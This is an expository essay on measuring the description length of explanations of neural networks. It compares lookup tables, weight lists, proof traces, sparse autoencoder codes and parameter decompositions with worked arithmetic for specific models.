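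The theorem describes growth and gives no useful figure for 16 bits. *Formalizing PARITY Circuit Lower Bounds in Lean* (Wesonga, 2026) gives a version with explicit constants, which the proof-checking program Lean has verified. For three layers, its lower limit exceeds one gate only when *n* reaches about 33 million. Wesonga does not claim that the constants are the best possible.

Three-layer circuits for parity are eventually far shorter than the table, since their size grows roughly like 2^√*n* while the table grows like 2ⁿ. But the gap between them and a formula with XOR eventually exceeds every constant factor and every fixed power of *n*. The gap is even wider when intermediate results can't be reused. *The Average Sensitivity of Bounded-Depth Formulas* (2015) proves that parity formulas with *d* + 1 layers must have size exponential in *d*(*n*^(1/*d*) − 1), so the exponent gains a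 factor of *d*.

Adding a primitive may shorten the description of one function but not of a similar one. Suppose a fixed-depth language gains a gate that tests whether the number of ones among its inputs is divisible by 3. Xu presents a theorem by Razborov and Smolensky showing that parity still needs exponentially many gates. The same holds for any two different primes, so a parity gate doesn't give short descriptions of divisibility by 3 either, and neither language is simply richer than the other.

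One reason to accept restrictions like these is that they can make a description easier to use. *A Strongly Exponential Separation of DNNFs from CNF Formulas* (2014) describes a trade-off between how short a language's descriptions are and how many questions one can answer from them efficiently. An OR of ANDs, for example, is long, but a reader can check each term separately.

Some restricted languages do describe parity briefly. *A Knowledge Compilation Map* (2011) gives the example of ordered decision diagrams, which test the inputs in a fixed order and follow an arrow after each one. For parity, the diagram only has to track whether the number of 1s so far is odd, so its size grows in proportion to *n*. The order of the inputs is also part of the description language, because for other functions it can greatly change the diagram's size. A diagram that tests whether two eight-bit strings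 are equal stays small if it alternates between them. If it reads all of one string first, it must distinguish 256 possible strings before it reaches the other.

### Defining new operations

One reply to these examples is that any sensible language would let a description define a new operation once and then reuse it, instead of spelling it out each time.

Naming intermediate results is enough to recover most of the loss. In *CNF Encodings of Parity*, Emdin, Kulikov and colleagues (2022) study an AND of ORs, which needs 2ⁿ⁻¹ parts for parity, just as an OR of ANDs does. Let *y* be the parity of the first eight of 16 bits. One group of 256 ORs can define *y*, and another 256 can require *y* and the last eight bits together to have odd parity. This reduces the number of ORs from 32,768 to 512. These contain 4,608 literals, which at seven bits each take about 32,000 bits. One definition therefore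 takes the formula from longer than the table to about half its length.

96 ORs are enough with three names, and 60 are enough with 15. Emdin and colleagues prove that *n* bits never require more than 4*n* ORs and always require at least 3*n* − 9, which is 39 for 16 bits.

Counting the parts of a description can mislead unless the count is converted into bits. *The CNF Encoding Complexity of Boolean Functions* (Krapivin, Przybocki and Subercaseaux, 2026) shows that, with extra variables, every function of *n* bits can be written as an AND of ORs, with the number of ORs at most proportional to 2^(*n*/2). Most of these functions have no description noticeably shorter than their table of 2ⁿ bits, so the ORs become very wide and the total number of bits barely falls.

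A defined operation can be applied to new inputs each time, whereas a named value stands for a single result. Defining XOR from AND, OR and NOT takes four leaves and three gates, or 21 bits in the code used for the formulas above, with one bit to name either argument. The description can then use XOR like any other gate. For 16-bit parity, it is 141 + 21 = 162 bits long, compared with 2,046 without the definition. For 32 bits, it is 338 bits long instead of 9,214. The lack of XOR therefore adds only 21 bits for any number of inputs if the language allows definitions, compared with 1,905 bits for 16 inputs and 8,897 for 32 if it doesn't.

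The same method works between any two complete gate sets that have finitely many gates with a fixed number of inputs each. One defines the first language's gates in the second, then copies the description unchanged, using labels of the same length for the newly defined gates. This is a smaller version of the interpreter proof, and the margin rule applies again, with the length of the definitions in place of the interpreter constant.

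A primitive that accepts any number of inputs, such as a parity gate for all *n*, needs a recursive definition. The parity of a string, for example, is its first bit XOR the parity of the rest. A language that allows recursive definitions and sets no limit on memory is generally universal, in which case the invariance theorem applies in full.

The charge has to be paid, however, or a description could define the whole 65,536-bit table as a single gate.

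## Network operations as primitives

The most direct description language for a neural network consists of the operations the network already performs: multiplication by weights, addition, and a fixed nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. A description in this language lists the weights and the order of the operations. It is perfectly faithful because running it is the same as running the network. Designers also choose the operations before training, so the choice cannot be tailored to what the network later learns.

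### The list of weights

Nanda and colleagues' network takes three symbols, *a*, *b* and an equals sign, and represents each as a row of 128 numbers. Four attention heads, which move information between positions, combine the three rows. A hidden layer of 512 units processes the result, and a final matrix converts the layer's output into a score for every symbol.

| Part of the network | Dimensions | Weights |
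|---|---|---|
| Symbols | 114 × 128 | 14,592 |
| Positions | 3 × 128 | 384 |
| Attention heads | 4 × 128 × 128 | 65,536 |
| Hidden layer, in and out | 2 × 128 × 512 | 131,072 |
| Scores | 128 × 114 | 14,592 |
| Total | | 226,176 |

At 32 bits per weight, the list takes about 7.24 million bits, 83 times the length of the 87,000-bit lookup table. Even at one bit per weight, the list would be 2.6 times as long as the table.

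The length of the list depends only on the network's dimensions, so it is the same before training, after the network memorises the training pairs and after it generalises. The length is therefore not evidence that the network has memorised its answers. It is also only an upper limit on the length of the shortest description.

Part of the list is redundant. Reordering the 512 hidden units doesn't change the output, and specifying their order takes about 3,900 bits. The output also stays the same if we change the coordinates of the 128 numbers passed between layers, change coordinates inside each attention head, or rescale each hidden unit, as long as we adjust the neighbouring matrices to compensate. Removing this redundancy eliminates about 25,000 of the 226,176 numbers, or about a ninth of the list, so any description shorter than the table must use much more structure than this.

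For a different task, the same kind of list is much shorter than the lookup table. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* studies small transformers that read four numbers between 0 and 63 and return the largest. Their dimensions imply 8,320 weights each, or about 266,000 bits. The lookup table has 64⁴ entries of six bits each, or about 100 million bits, which is nearly 400 times as many. Listing the weights requires no understanding of the network. But 266,000 bits are far too few to store 16.8 million unrelated answers, so the comparison rules out a network that stores every answer separately. It doesn't show how the network finds the largest number.

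The modular network's list of weights is longer than its table because the table is small. If a network with the same internal widths could learn addition for any modulus, its list of weights would become shorter than the table at a modulus of about 1,275. With eight bits per weight instead of 32, this would happen at about 545. For moduli in between, the precision of the weights can therefore determine which is shorter.

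### The network or its run

Jason Gross, lead author of the work on compact proofs, wrote in a reply to the interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq that the list of weights is the wrong thing to measure. Bushnaq had argued in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a thread of short posts on LessWrong, that debates about the trade-off between an explanation's completeness and its description length are premature. He says he doesn't understand how GPT-4 can talk at all, much as a 17th-century scholar wouldn't understand how a Toyota Corolla can move. The scholar would first need to learn what a combustion engine is, and a drawing of every plate and cable wouldn't help. For language models, Bushnaq would like a sketch of a Python program that could talk and that he could write himself, without a training procedure to set the numbers.

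Gross replied that the brute-force length to compare against is that of "the program trace of running the network on every datapoint in pretrain", a record of every step of the computation. In his view, a scholar who knew that a spark can jump between two pieces of metal, and that petrol ignites and expands, could follow a frame-by-frame account of the car and would eventually be convinced that it can move. The remaining difficulty would be for one person to hold the whole account in mind. He thinks we already have building blocks of this kind for neural networks in floating-point operations, which add and multiply numbers stored at limited precision.

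Nanda and colleagues' network does about 277,500 multiplications for one pair of inputs, or about 3.5 billion for all 12,769 pairs. A trace that records every product at 32 bits would take about 113 billion bits, nearly 16,000 times as many as the list of weights takes.

In a universal language, however, the trace is hardly more complex than the weights, because a program that contains the weights needs only a little more code to go through all the pairs and print every step. Gross's length therefore differs from Kolmogorov complexity and is closer to the amount of computation that somebody has to follow or check.

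Gross and Bushnaq want different things from an explanation. A complete trace shows whether the network produces a given output. Bushnaq asks how any program could produce such outputs. Most of what he wants is the step Gross leaves for later, which is making the explanation small enough that one person can hold it in mind. Elsewhere in the thread, Bushnaq grants that one can write any network in terms of its own basic units, but adds that this doesn't help much in understanding it.

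The sketch he wants may not exist, as several people objected. One guessed that a program translated from a TinyStories-type model, which writes simple children's stories, would be tens or hundreds of megabytes of tangled code. One such model has 21 million weights, which take 84 megabytes at 32 bits each. If the guess is right, the program would be about as long as the list of weights it replaces.

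### Complete descriptions that explain little

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the trace of a single computation the straightforward explanation. If a network *f* returns *y* for the input *x*, the trace lists the operations that lead from *x* to *y*, and it is a formal proof that *f*(*x*) = *y*. Every network has such an explanation for every input. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't consider it a good one, because it is neither concise nor illuminating.

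They suggest that the length of an explanation people can understand should grow more slowly than the number of parameters and should not grow with the number of input examples. A trace over a whole dataset fails the second condition because each input adds the same number of steps. The list of weights meets the second condition but fails the first because its length is proportional to the number of parameters.

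*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes the number of entities in an explanation from the explanation's conciseness, defined as its description length relative to a background theory. If we counted entities in a network, an entire attention head would count the same as a single weight.

Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, asks whether a full list of matrices is an algorithm. He defines an algorithm as a finite graph whose edges carry operations on some kind of data. A program implements the algorithm if it can be built by replacing each edge with a smaller program. For example, one version of Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor uses division with remainder, and another uses repeated subtraction. Every program that implements the subtraction version also implements the remainder version, but not the other way round, because there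 are other ways to compute a remainder. So one program can implement several algorithms, some more detailed than others.

With suitable data and operations, a network's sequence of matrices also fits this definition. Seiller argues that it should nonetheless not count as algorithmically informative, because algorithms are meant to be intelligible descriptions that people can communicate. He therefore adds a condition on length. Choose a function *f* that grows more slowly than its argument, so that *f*(*n*)/*n* approaches zero as *n* increases. A program P then has an *f-succinct algorithm* if it implements some algorithm A with

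size(A) ≤ *f*(size(P)).

Seiller leaves the choice of *f* open, and for a single network that choice makes a large difference. If the program size *n* is the modular network's 7.24 million bits, the algorithm may have at most about 2,690 bits when *f*(*n*) is the square root of *n*, and about 318,000 when *f*(*n*) is *n*/log₂(*n*). The second limit is more than three times the length of the lookup table, so an algorithm can be succinct compared with the network and still be longer than the table.

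Seiller also shows that the share of programs of size *n* with an f-succinct algorithm approaches zero as *n* grows. He proves this by counting descriptions, as in the argument that short descriptions are scarce. He concludes that one should not expect succinct algorithms for generic settings of a network's parameters. However, training doesn't pick settings at random, so a particular trained network may still have a succinct algorithm.

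The counting argument also needs a fixed procedure for turning an algorithm into a program. Otherwise, one could draw a graph with a single edge labeled "do what the network does" and then replace that edge with the whole network. Every program would then have an algorithm of almost no length. This is the same loophole as a gate that contains an entire lookup table, and the fix is again to count the length of what the label stands for.

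### The length of a proof

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* turns Gross's idea into a measurement. Each proof guarantees that a given network reaches at least a certain accuracy, and it has two parts. The first is a general argument that a certain computation, run on the weights of any network with the same architecture, never returns more than that network's true accuracy. The second is the trace of running that computation on the given network. The trace makes up nearly all of the proof's length, so Gross and his co-authors estimate the length by counting floating-point operations.

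"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies 151 networks trained to find the largest of four numbers, with an average accuracy of 99.92%. A brute-force proof of a network's accuracy runs it on all 16.8 million sequences, while the shorter proofs use knowledge of the mechanism. The single attention head gives about 3.4 times as much attention to a number for each increase of one, and copies the numbers it attends to. The order of the four numbers hardly matters.

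The "cubic" proof uses this to group the sequences. It checks sequences with at most three distinct numbers: the largest, the last, and possibly one smaller number. It then extends the result to sequences with more distinct numbers by assuming the worst case. The number of cases grows with the cube of the number of possible input values instead of the fourth power. Further proofs replace parts of the network with simpler approximations and add an allowance for the error.

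| Proof | Estimated operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, with a cruder error bound | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

A shorter proof may guarantee less, so it isn't automatically better. In *40*, an episode of his podcast AXRP, Filan (2025) interviewed Gross about how to make the comparison fair. Without any understanding, one can run the network on half of the sequences, check that it answers them correctly, and claim an accuracy of 50%. The accuracy guaranteed by brute force therefore rises in proportion to the number of sequences run, reaching the true accuracy when all of them have been run. An explanation has to guarantee more than brute force does for the same work. Guaranteeing 95.31% by brute force would require running about 95% of the sequences, which is about four million times the work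 of the cubic proof.

This factor depends on how one counts operations, though the cubic proof is shorter either way. The published estimate comes to about eight million operations per sequence for a network with 8,320 weights, but a network of that size needs only about 25,000 multiplications and additions. Even at 25,000 operations per sequence, the brute-force proof would be about 12,500 times as long as the cubic proof at its published operation count.

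The choice of proof system matters more. In his earlier slides, *Guarantees-Driven Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross proposed minimising the length of a proof "in any formal system". In the interview with Filan, he adds that the system has to be first-order, or else one should measure the time needed to check the proof. This is probably because some proof systems can carry out computations themselves, so a brute-force proof could be short, containing little more than an instruction to run the network on every input. Measuring checking time avoids this problem because the checker still has to carry out those computations.

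If two systems both spell out every operation, switching between them is like changing the gates in a circuit. The proofs being compared grow by similar factors, so the ratio of their lengths changes little. Gross deliberately excludes the time needed to find a proof, just as people don't normally count the time spent studying a network as part of the explanation.

Subtracting the length of a proof from the length of a lookup table requires converting one of them, because the proof is measured in operations and the table in bits. At 32 bits per result, the trace of the cubic proof would take about 1.07 billion bits, ten times as many as the table of outputs. The sub-cubic trace would take 67 million, two thirds of the table, but it guarantees only 70% accuracy. A proof also has to do more than a table, which lists outputs without proving that the network gives them.

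The main obstacle to shorter proofs is noise, meaning small contributions to the computation that follow no known pattern. Ordinary tests show that they hardly affect the answers, but a proof has to allow for the worst way they could combine. In Gross's example from the attention calculation, the leftover noise is a product of four matrices. The largest difference between two entries in the same row of the product is about 1.85. A standard bound on the finished product gives 10.7. Bounding the four matrices separately takes less computation but raises the bound to 43, and a method that takes even less computation gives more than 2,700. A long proof or a weak guarantee can therefore result from crude bounding methods, even when the network has a simple mechanism.

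Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare four interpretability methods in *Evaluating Explanations* and consider compact proofs promising, because these proofs take account of many qualities of a good explanation. Later work has applied the method to networks that learned group operations. Gross also describes attempts to build proofs from learned dictionaries of features, and to retrain networks so that they contain less noise. Retraining might make a proof possible, but the proof would be about the retrained network.

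### Compressing the weights

One can also keep the operations fixed and shorten the description of the weights. In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) did this for networks that learn modular arithmetic. They made the weights coarser, for example by rounding them to fewer values, while keeping the network's loss, a measure of its errors, within a chosen tolerance. They then compressed the result with a general-purpose compressor and used the compressed file size as the network's complexity. During training, this size rose as the networks memorised and fell as they generalised.

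The measure therefore detects a change that a plain list of weights misses. Making the compressed file shorter than the lookup table is much harder. For the 226,176 weights of Nanda and colleagues' network, this requires less than 0.39 bits per weight. Suppose rounding leaves 15 possible values, with zero the most common and the other 14 equally frequent. If 90% of the weights round to zero, an ideal code based on these frequencies needs about 192,000 bits, more than twice the length of the table. The encoded weights take fewer bits than the table only when over 96% of them are zero.

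The result depends first on the tolerance. A looser tolerance allows coarser rounding and a smaller file, but the rounded network may give different answers from the original. To compare the file with the lookup table, one would have to add a list of corrections for those answers to the file.

The measured length also depends on the compressor. General-purpose compressors mainly exploit repeated strings and frequent symbols, so they might hardly shorten a row of weights that follows a smooth wave, even though a program could generate the row from a short formula. Reordering the hidden units can also change the file size without changing the network's outputs.

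The fall in compressed size is better evidence about the later network than about the earlier one, because the compressor may have missed an equally short description of the memorising network. The result would be more convincing if several compressors produced the same rise and fall, though they could all miss the same short descriptions.

### Programs made of transformer operations

Weights and multiplications describe a network in very small steps. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) proposes a programming language called RASP with larger steps, which correspond to the parts of a transformer. Each variable is a sequence with one value per position. Some instructions apply a function to every position separately, as a transformer's hidden layers do. Two others, *select* and *aggregate*, together represent an attention head. *Select* compares positions in pairs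 and marks the ones to combine, and *aggregate* averages the values at the marked positions.

A RASP program can find the largest of four numbers in two rounds. For each number, it counts how many of the others are larger, and then it averages the numbers whose count is zero. The program needs about a dozen symbols, or about 60 bits at five bits each. It works unchanged for longer sequences, while the lookup table grows 64-fold with each additional number.

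This program needs corrections to describe the trained networks' outputs. A network that is 99.92% accurate gives a wrong answer for about 13,400 of the 16.8 million sequences. Listing these errors separately takes 30 bits each, or about 403,000 bits in total, so the rule with its corrections is longer than the 266,000-bit list of weights. Specifying the errors' addresses jointly reduces the total to about 238,000 bits, slightly less than the list of weights. Which description is shorter therefore depends on how one writes the errors, but both are less than 1% of the length of the table, so the table is clearly the longest in either language.

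The program also differs from the network's mechanism. The network has a single attention layer, which gives every number some weight and larger numbers much more. The program uses *select* twice, and *select* either marks a position or doesn't. If RASP had an instruction that returned the largest of the marked values, the program would need to use *select* only once. That would make it even shorter, but no closer to what the network does.

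Instructions for single positions can leave out much of the computation, as modular addition shows. RASP allows any function in these instructions, on the grounds that a large enough hidden layer can approximate it. Once attention has brought *a* and *b* to the same position, "*a* + *b* mod 113" is therefore one instruction. In the actual network, this step involves a hidden layer with 131,072 weights, and the program doesn't describe how they produce the answer. If the language required a full table for every function it uses, this instruction alone would take 87,000 bits and the saving would disappear.

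Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) restricted the instruction set further in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* Their language, RASP-L, leaves out operations they expect to be hard for transformers to learn. For example, a program may compare positions or move to the next one, but may not do arbitrary arithmetic with them. They conjecture that transformers trained on short inputs tend to succeed on longer ones if a short RASP-L program solves the task for every length.

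One way to test a choice of primitives is to check whether short programs built from them predict which tasks a network extends to longer inputs. If short programs in RASP-L predict this and short programs in another language do not, that is a reason to prefer RASP-L for measuring explanation length. Zhou and colleagues conjecture that short RASP-L programs do predict it, and they report that the conjecture fits most known cases. This support is weaker than it would be for a language designed without knowledge of those cases, since earlier work had already shown which tasks were difficult for transformers.

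They also used the conjecture to improve results on parity and addition, two tasks on which transformers often fail for longer inputs. They changed the format of the inputs and intermediate steps so that a short program could solve each task. The length of a RASP-L program therefore depends on the format of the data as well as on the instructions, even when the arithmetic stays the same.

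## Learned features and parameter components as primitives

Many interpretability methods learn their primitives from the trained network, so each one stands for something that particular network represents or does. A network's operations, by contrast, are the same before and after training. Learned primitives can make descriptions much shorter, but the language then depends on the network it describes. Its *definition length*, the number of bits needed to define the primitives in a plainer language, can be very large.

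### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train on the activations of the network they want to explain. Its encoder turns each list of activations into a much longer list of feature values, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder stores one direction per feature, and each direction is a list of numbers as long as the list of activations. The decoder approximately reconstructs the activations by multiplying each direction by its feature's value and adding up the results.

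Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat the autoencoder as a two-part code. Suppose somebody wants to send a network's activations to a friend. They send the decoder once, and then the nonzero feature values for each token, which is a word or part of a word. The values take at most about

L₀ × (B + log₂ D) bits per token.

L₀ is the average number of nonzero features, B is the number of bits for each nonzero value, and D is the number of features in the dictionary. Saying which feature a value belongs to takes log₂ D bits.

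Their example is layer 8 of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Each token has 768 activations in that layer, and the example allows seven bits for each.

| Code | L₀ | D | Published bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 |
| Raw activations | – | – | 5,376 |
| One-hot code | 1 | 50,257¹²⁸ | 13,993 |

The one-hot code is a kind of lookup table. It has a separate feature for every possible text of 128 tokens, so only one feature is active at a time. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so naming one text takes 128 × log₂(50,257), or about 1,999 bits. The published figure of 13,993 is seven times this number, but the formula adds seven bits instead of multiplying by seven. The result should be about 2,006 bits, which makes the one-hot description much shorter than the raw activations' and not much longer than the autoencoder's.

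The autoencoder is also the only one of the three that loses information. It accounts for 93% of the variance in the activations, and Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison slightly unfair. A rough estimate suggests that correcting the errors would remove nearly all of the autoencoder's saving over the raw activations. With 7% of the variance unexplained, the errors are typically about a quarter of the size of the activations, so correcting each number takes about 1.9 fewer bits than sending it from scratch. Correcting all 768 numbers takes about 3,900 bits. With the features, the total is about 5,310 bits, only about 70 fewer than the raw activations.

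Small errors might not affect what the network does, so they may not all be worth correcting. But then a code for the raw activations should be allowed the same error. An ideal code with that much error would need at most about 1,470 bits, close to the autoencoder's 1,405.

### Paying for the dictionary

The 1,405 bits don't include the decoder. Ayonrinde and colleagues treat the decoder's length as a constant because it doesn't grow with the amount of text, so its share per token approaches zero as the text gets longer. The same reasoning applies to the additive constant in the invariance theorem. Translating the features into a plain programming language takes a short program that adds up weighted directions, plus the dictionary of directions, which accounts for nearly all of the added length.

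Their paper doesn't calculate this cost, but the arithmetic is simple. A dictionary of 25,000 features with 768 numbers each, at seven bits per number, takes

25,000 × 768 × 7 ≈ 134 million bits.

The autoencoder saves 5,376 − 1,405 = 3,971 bits per token, so it offsets the bits needed to describe the dictionary after about 34,000 tokens, or 265 texts of 128 tokens, which is very little text for a language model. With the corrections included, however, it saves only about 70 bits per token and needs around two million tokens to offset the dictionary.

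For a small network, the dictionary may take more bits to write down than it ever saves. Nanda and colleagues' network for addition modulo 113 passes lists of 128 numbers between its layers, so each direction in the dictionary takes 128 numbers. A dictionary of only 100 directions takes 89,600 bits at seven bits per number, more than the 87,000-bit lookup table for the network's outputs. The dictionary could still shorten a record of the network's activations.

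The network's own weights are also sent only once, however much text is described. If we ignored everything sent only once, length alone would favour sending the whole network, which explains nothing. Someone who has the weights can recompute all the activations exactly from the text, which takes about 16 bits per token. GPT-2 has about 124 million weights, or 4 billion bits at 32 bits each, so even with the weights counted, this code becomes shorter than the autoencoder's after roughly three million tokens.

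Ayonrinde and colleagues rule this out with a separate condition, independent additivity. People must be able to understand each feature on its own, and the explanation of several features together must be the sum of their separate explanations. A decoder that adds up directions meets this condition, but one that combines features in more complicated ways, as GPT-2 would, does not. The condition therefore restricts the language before anyone measures a length.

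### Precision and dictionary size

The number of bits per value also affects which code is shortest. The lengths below exclude corrections and dictionaries. They all use the formula, so the one-hot figures differ from the published one.

| Bits per value (B) | Sparse autoencoder | Raw activations | One-hot code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,015 | 768 | 2,000 |
| 7 | 1,405 | 5,376 | 2,006 |
| 16 | 1,990 | 12,288 | 2,015 |
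| 32 | 3,030 | 24,576 | 2,031 |

The raw activations give the shortest description at one bit per value, although they would hardly be usable at that precision. Above about 16 bits per value, the one-hot code gives a shorter description than the autoencoder because it sends only one value per token instead of 65. This advantage disappears when the description length includes the dictionary, since the one-hot code's dictionary has 50,257¹²⁸ entries, too many for anyone to write down.

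Doubling the dictionary to 50,000 features adds one bit to the name of every active feature. This shortens the description of each token only if the average number of active features falls from 65 to 62 or fewer. If it fell to 60, each token would take about 48 fewer bits, but the larger dictionary would take another 134 million bits to describe, so the total would be shorter only after 2.8 million tokens. The best dictionary for a network therefore depends on how much text the explanation has to cover.

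Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the trade-off between sparsity and dictionary size on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They trained autoencoders of different sizes and compared those with the same reconstruction error, using about five bits per nonzero value. Small dictionaries with many active features contained dots and short fragments. Very large dictionaries with few active features contained something close to whole digits from the set. Dictionaries in between gave the shortest descriptions, and their features looked like pen strokes that several digits could share.

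This is encouraging, because the measure rejected near-copies of the training images without a built-in definition of a stroke. But the autoencoders learned from the images themselves, so the result doesn't show that a network trained to recognise digits uses strokes. The lengths also exclude the bits needed to describe the dictionary. At five bits per number, a dictionary of 1,000 features with 784 pixels each would add about 65 bits per image when divided among 60,000 training images, which would favour small dictionaries even more.

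A related problem is feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one feature with several more specific ones. Suppose A and B are each present in 10% of inputs. A dictionary can have one entry for each, or separate entries for "only A", "only B" and "both". The three-entry dictionary always has fewer active features on average, so a method that rewards only sparsity will select it. Ayonrinde and colleagues instead count the bits needed to specify which entries are active, and code each entry separately. If A and B are independent, the two entries take 0.94 bits per input and the three entries take 0.95. If A and B occur together in 8% of inputs, the three entries take only 0.69 bits.

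The preference depends on coding the entries separately. Both dictionaries describe the same four cases, so a code that accounted for the correlation between entries would give both dictionaries the same length. Changing the rules for combining features can have a similar effect. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest sending "bird" only when "animal" is active, which always takes fewer bits than separate entries for birds and other animals.

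### Who chooses the parts

Lee Sharkey, who co-wrote *Interpretability as Compression*, posted a research agenda in 2024. A commenter asked him for a definition of description length by which sparse autoencoders would give especially short explanations. Sharkey replied that he had no formal definition and that he preferred the word "description", because an explanation must also include what the mathematical objects mean. He used the length of a description to mean the set of objects it uses. For example, one can describe some networks by their neurons or by the regions of input space in which they behave linearly. There are exponentially more regions than neurons, so the description by regions is much longer.

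Sharkey then agreed with the commenter's summary of his position. As a description of the network alone, an autoencoder is longer than a list of neurons. It becomes short when describing what the network does on a dataset, because one only has to list the few parts that are active on each input.

But the commenter doubted that anyone had a good understanding of "parts", "active" or how to compress the resulting list. He argued that, unless arbitrary programs are allowed, the measured length depends heavily on which parts a description may use. Sharkey said he would also like a definition in terms of Turing machines or Kolmogorov complexity, but didn't feel well placed to provide one because he wasn't yet used to thinking in those terms.

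The GPT-2 figures support the commenter. Whether the autoencoder gives the shortest description depends on the precision, whether the dictionary counts toward the length, and whether the decoder may do more than add. Allowing arbitrary programs would restore the invariance theorem's guarantee, but it would also allow a program that contains the whole network. Gauderis and colleagues accept that an explanation's complexity depends on the interpreter's goals, prior knowledge and abilities. To avoid relying on human judgement, they calculate an upper bound from how the model itself is divided into parts.

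### Splitting the weights into components

One way to restrict the choice of parts is to require them to add up to the network's weights. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues that activation-based methods don't yet offer a canonical way to divide a model into a small set of reusable mechanisms, and that the weights are a natural place to look for these mechanisms because training puts them there.

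*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition for this purpose. A component is a list with one number for every weight in the network, so it can extend over several layers. The components should sum to the original weights, and as few as possible should be needed to reproduce the network's output on any given input. Each component should also be simple, as measured by the rank of its matrices. A matrix of rank one is a column of numbers multiplied by a row, and the rank of any other matrix is the smallest number of such products that sum to it.

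For each input, the length of the description is the sum over the active components of

log₂ C + α × rank,

where C is the number of components and the rank is added up over all layers. The logarithm pays for naming the component. The weight α originally stands for the bits that record how strongly a component affects the output, but in practice researchers set it themselves.

The setting α controls how finely the method divides the network. As α grows without limit, every component ends up with rank one. If α is zero, all the components merge into one. Naming the only component takes no bits, so the description has length zero even though that component contains the entire network, much as a single gate can hide a whole lookup table.

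Rank also depends on the network's architecture. Braun and colleagues note that a computation spread over several layers may have a higher total rank than essentially the same computation in one layer. Their measure can therefore make the multi-layer version look more complex.

Researchers tested parameter decomposition on toy networks whose parts they thought they knew. One network compresses five inputs into two numbers and then reconstructs the inputs. Usually only one or a few inputs are active, and each uses its own column of the weight matrix, so the five columns are natural candidates for the parts. Parameter decomposition can find all five, while singular value decomposition, a standard way to split a matrix, can find at most two because the matrix has rank two.

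In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) repeated the test with a revised method. It divides each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents and learns to predict which of them matter for each input. Removing any combination of the others, completely or partly, should leave the output unchanged, and the researchers test this during training with random removals. The method no longer needs a preset number of active components.

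The following table compares the parts each method found with the columns of the original matrix. A direction score of 1 means the parts and columns point the same way, and a size ratio of 1 means they are equally large.

| Toy network | Attribution-based: direction | Attribution-based: size | Stochastic: direction | Stochastic: size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 inputs, 2 numbers | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
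| 40 inputs, 10 numbers | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |

Both methods find the right directions, and the stochastic method also gets the sizes nearly right. The stochastic method also passed a test that the earlier method failed, in which researchers inserted a matrix that passes its input on unchanged. It found exactly two subcomponents in the smaller network and ten in the larger one, matching the rank of the inserted matrix. Because the subcomponents must sum to the weights, adding more of them brings no further gain. A sparse autoencoder or similar method could keep producing more specific features for such a step.

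The methods give different results on a toy network that computes 100 simple functions with 50 neurons. In the matrix that leads into the neurons, both find 100 parts, one for each function. In the matrix that leads out of them, the attribution-based method again finds about 100. The stochastic method finds 50 subcomponents that are nearly always active together, and so treats them as one component of rank 50. Bushnaq and colleagues were unsure beforehand which answer was right. They now favour the single component and think the attribution-based method had a badly chosen setting for the number of active parts. But the stochastic method also splits this matrix into roughly one part per function if it puts too much weight on using few parts.

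Description length wouldn't favour their answer, the single component. Suppose only one function is active and each of the 100 parts has rank one. For the outgoing matrix alone, naming one part takes 6.6 bits and its rank adds α bits, while the single component takes 50α bits. The description using the 100 parts is therefore shorter whenever α exceeds about 0.14 bits. The argument for the single component is instead that it matches the network's computation more closely.

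### A small language model in 205 parts

A successor method, adversarial parameter decomposition, replaces some of the random removals in training with removals chosen to do as much damage as possible. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. The method splits 24 matrices into 9,972 subcomponents that the model uses, with an average of 205 active at each position in a text.

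Naming 205 of 9,972 subcomponents separately takes about 2,720 bits per position, while writing down the model's most likely next token takes about 16. For any set of texts, a lookup table of these tokens is therefore much shorter than a list of the active subcomponents, so that list can only save bits compared with a record of the run.

The subcomponents also don't capture all of the model's behaviour. When the researchers kept only the subcomponents that mattered on each input, the model's prediction loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94. The original model had reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training.

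The dictionary is also long. A subcomponent of an attention matrix contains 1,536 numbers, and one in a hidden layer contains 3,840. The 9,972 subcomponents therefore contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, while the matrices they replace contain about 28 million. Bushnaq and colleagues leave out the dictionary's length when they use description length to group subcomponents into larger components, because it is counted only once and becomes negligible for a large enough dataset.

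Their grouping rule shows how much depends on α. Take two subcomponents that are active equally often, and let *q* be the share of those occasions on which the other is active too. For *k* groups, merging the pair shortens the description if

α < *q*/(1 − *q*) × log₂(*k*)/2.

With 9,972 groups, subcomponents that occur together half the time (*q* = 0.5) merge if α is below about 6.6, and those that occur together 90% of the time (*q* = 0.9) merge if α is below about 60. At α = 10, only the second kind merge. Bushnaq and colleagues say they did not tune α carefully because most subcomponents were easy enough to interpret on their own.

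Bushnaq and colleagues also call the length of the active weights only a proxy for their goal, a short description of the computation those weights perform. Their diagrams show how strongly one subcomponent influences another, but nobody can calculate the model's output from the diagrams alone. They consider it an open problem to find a general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is.

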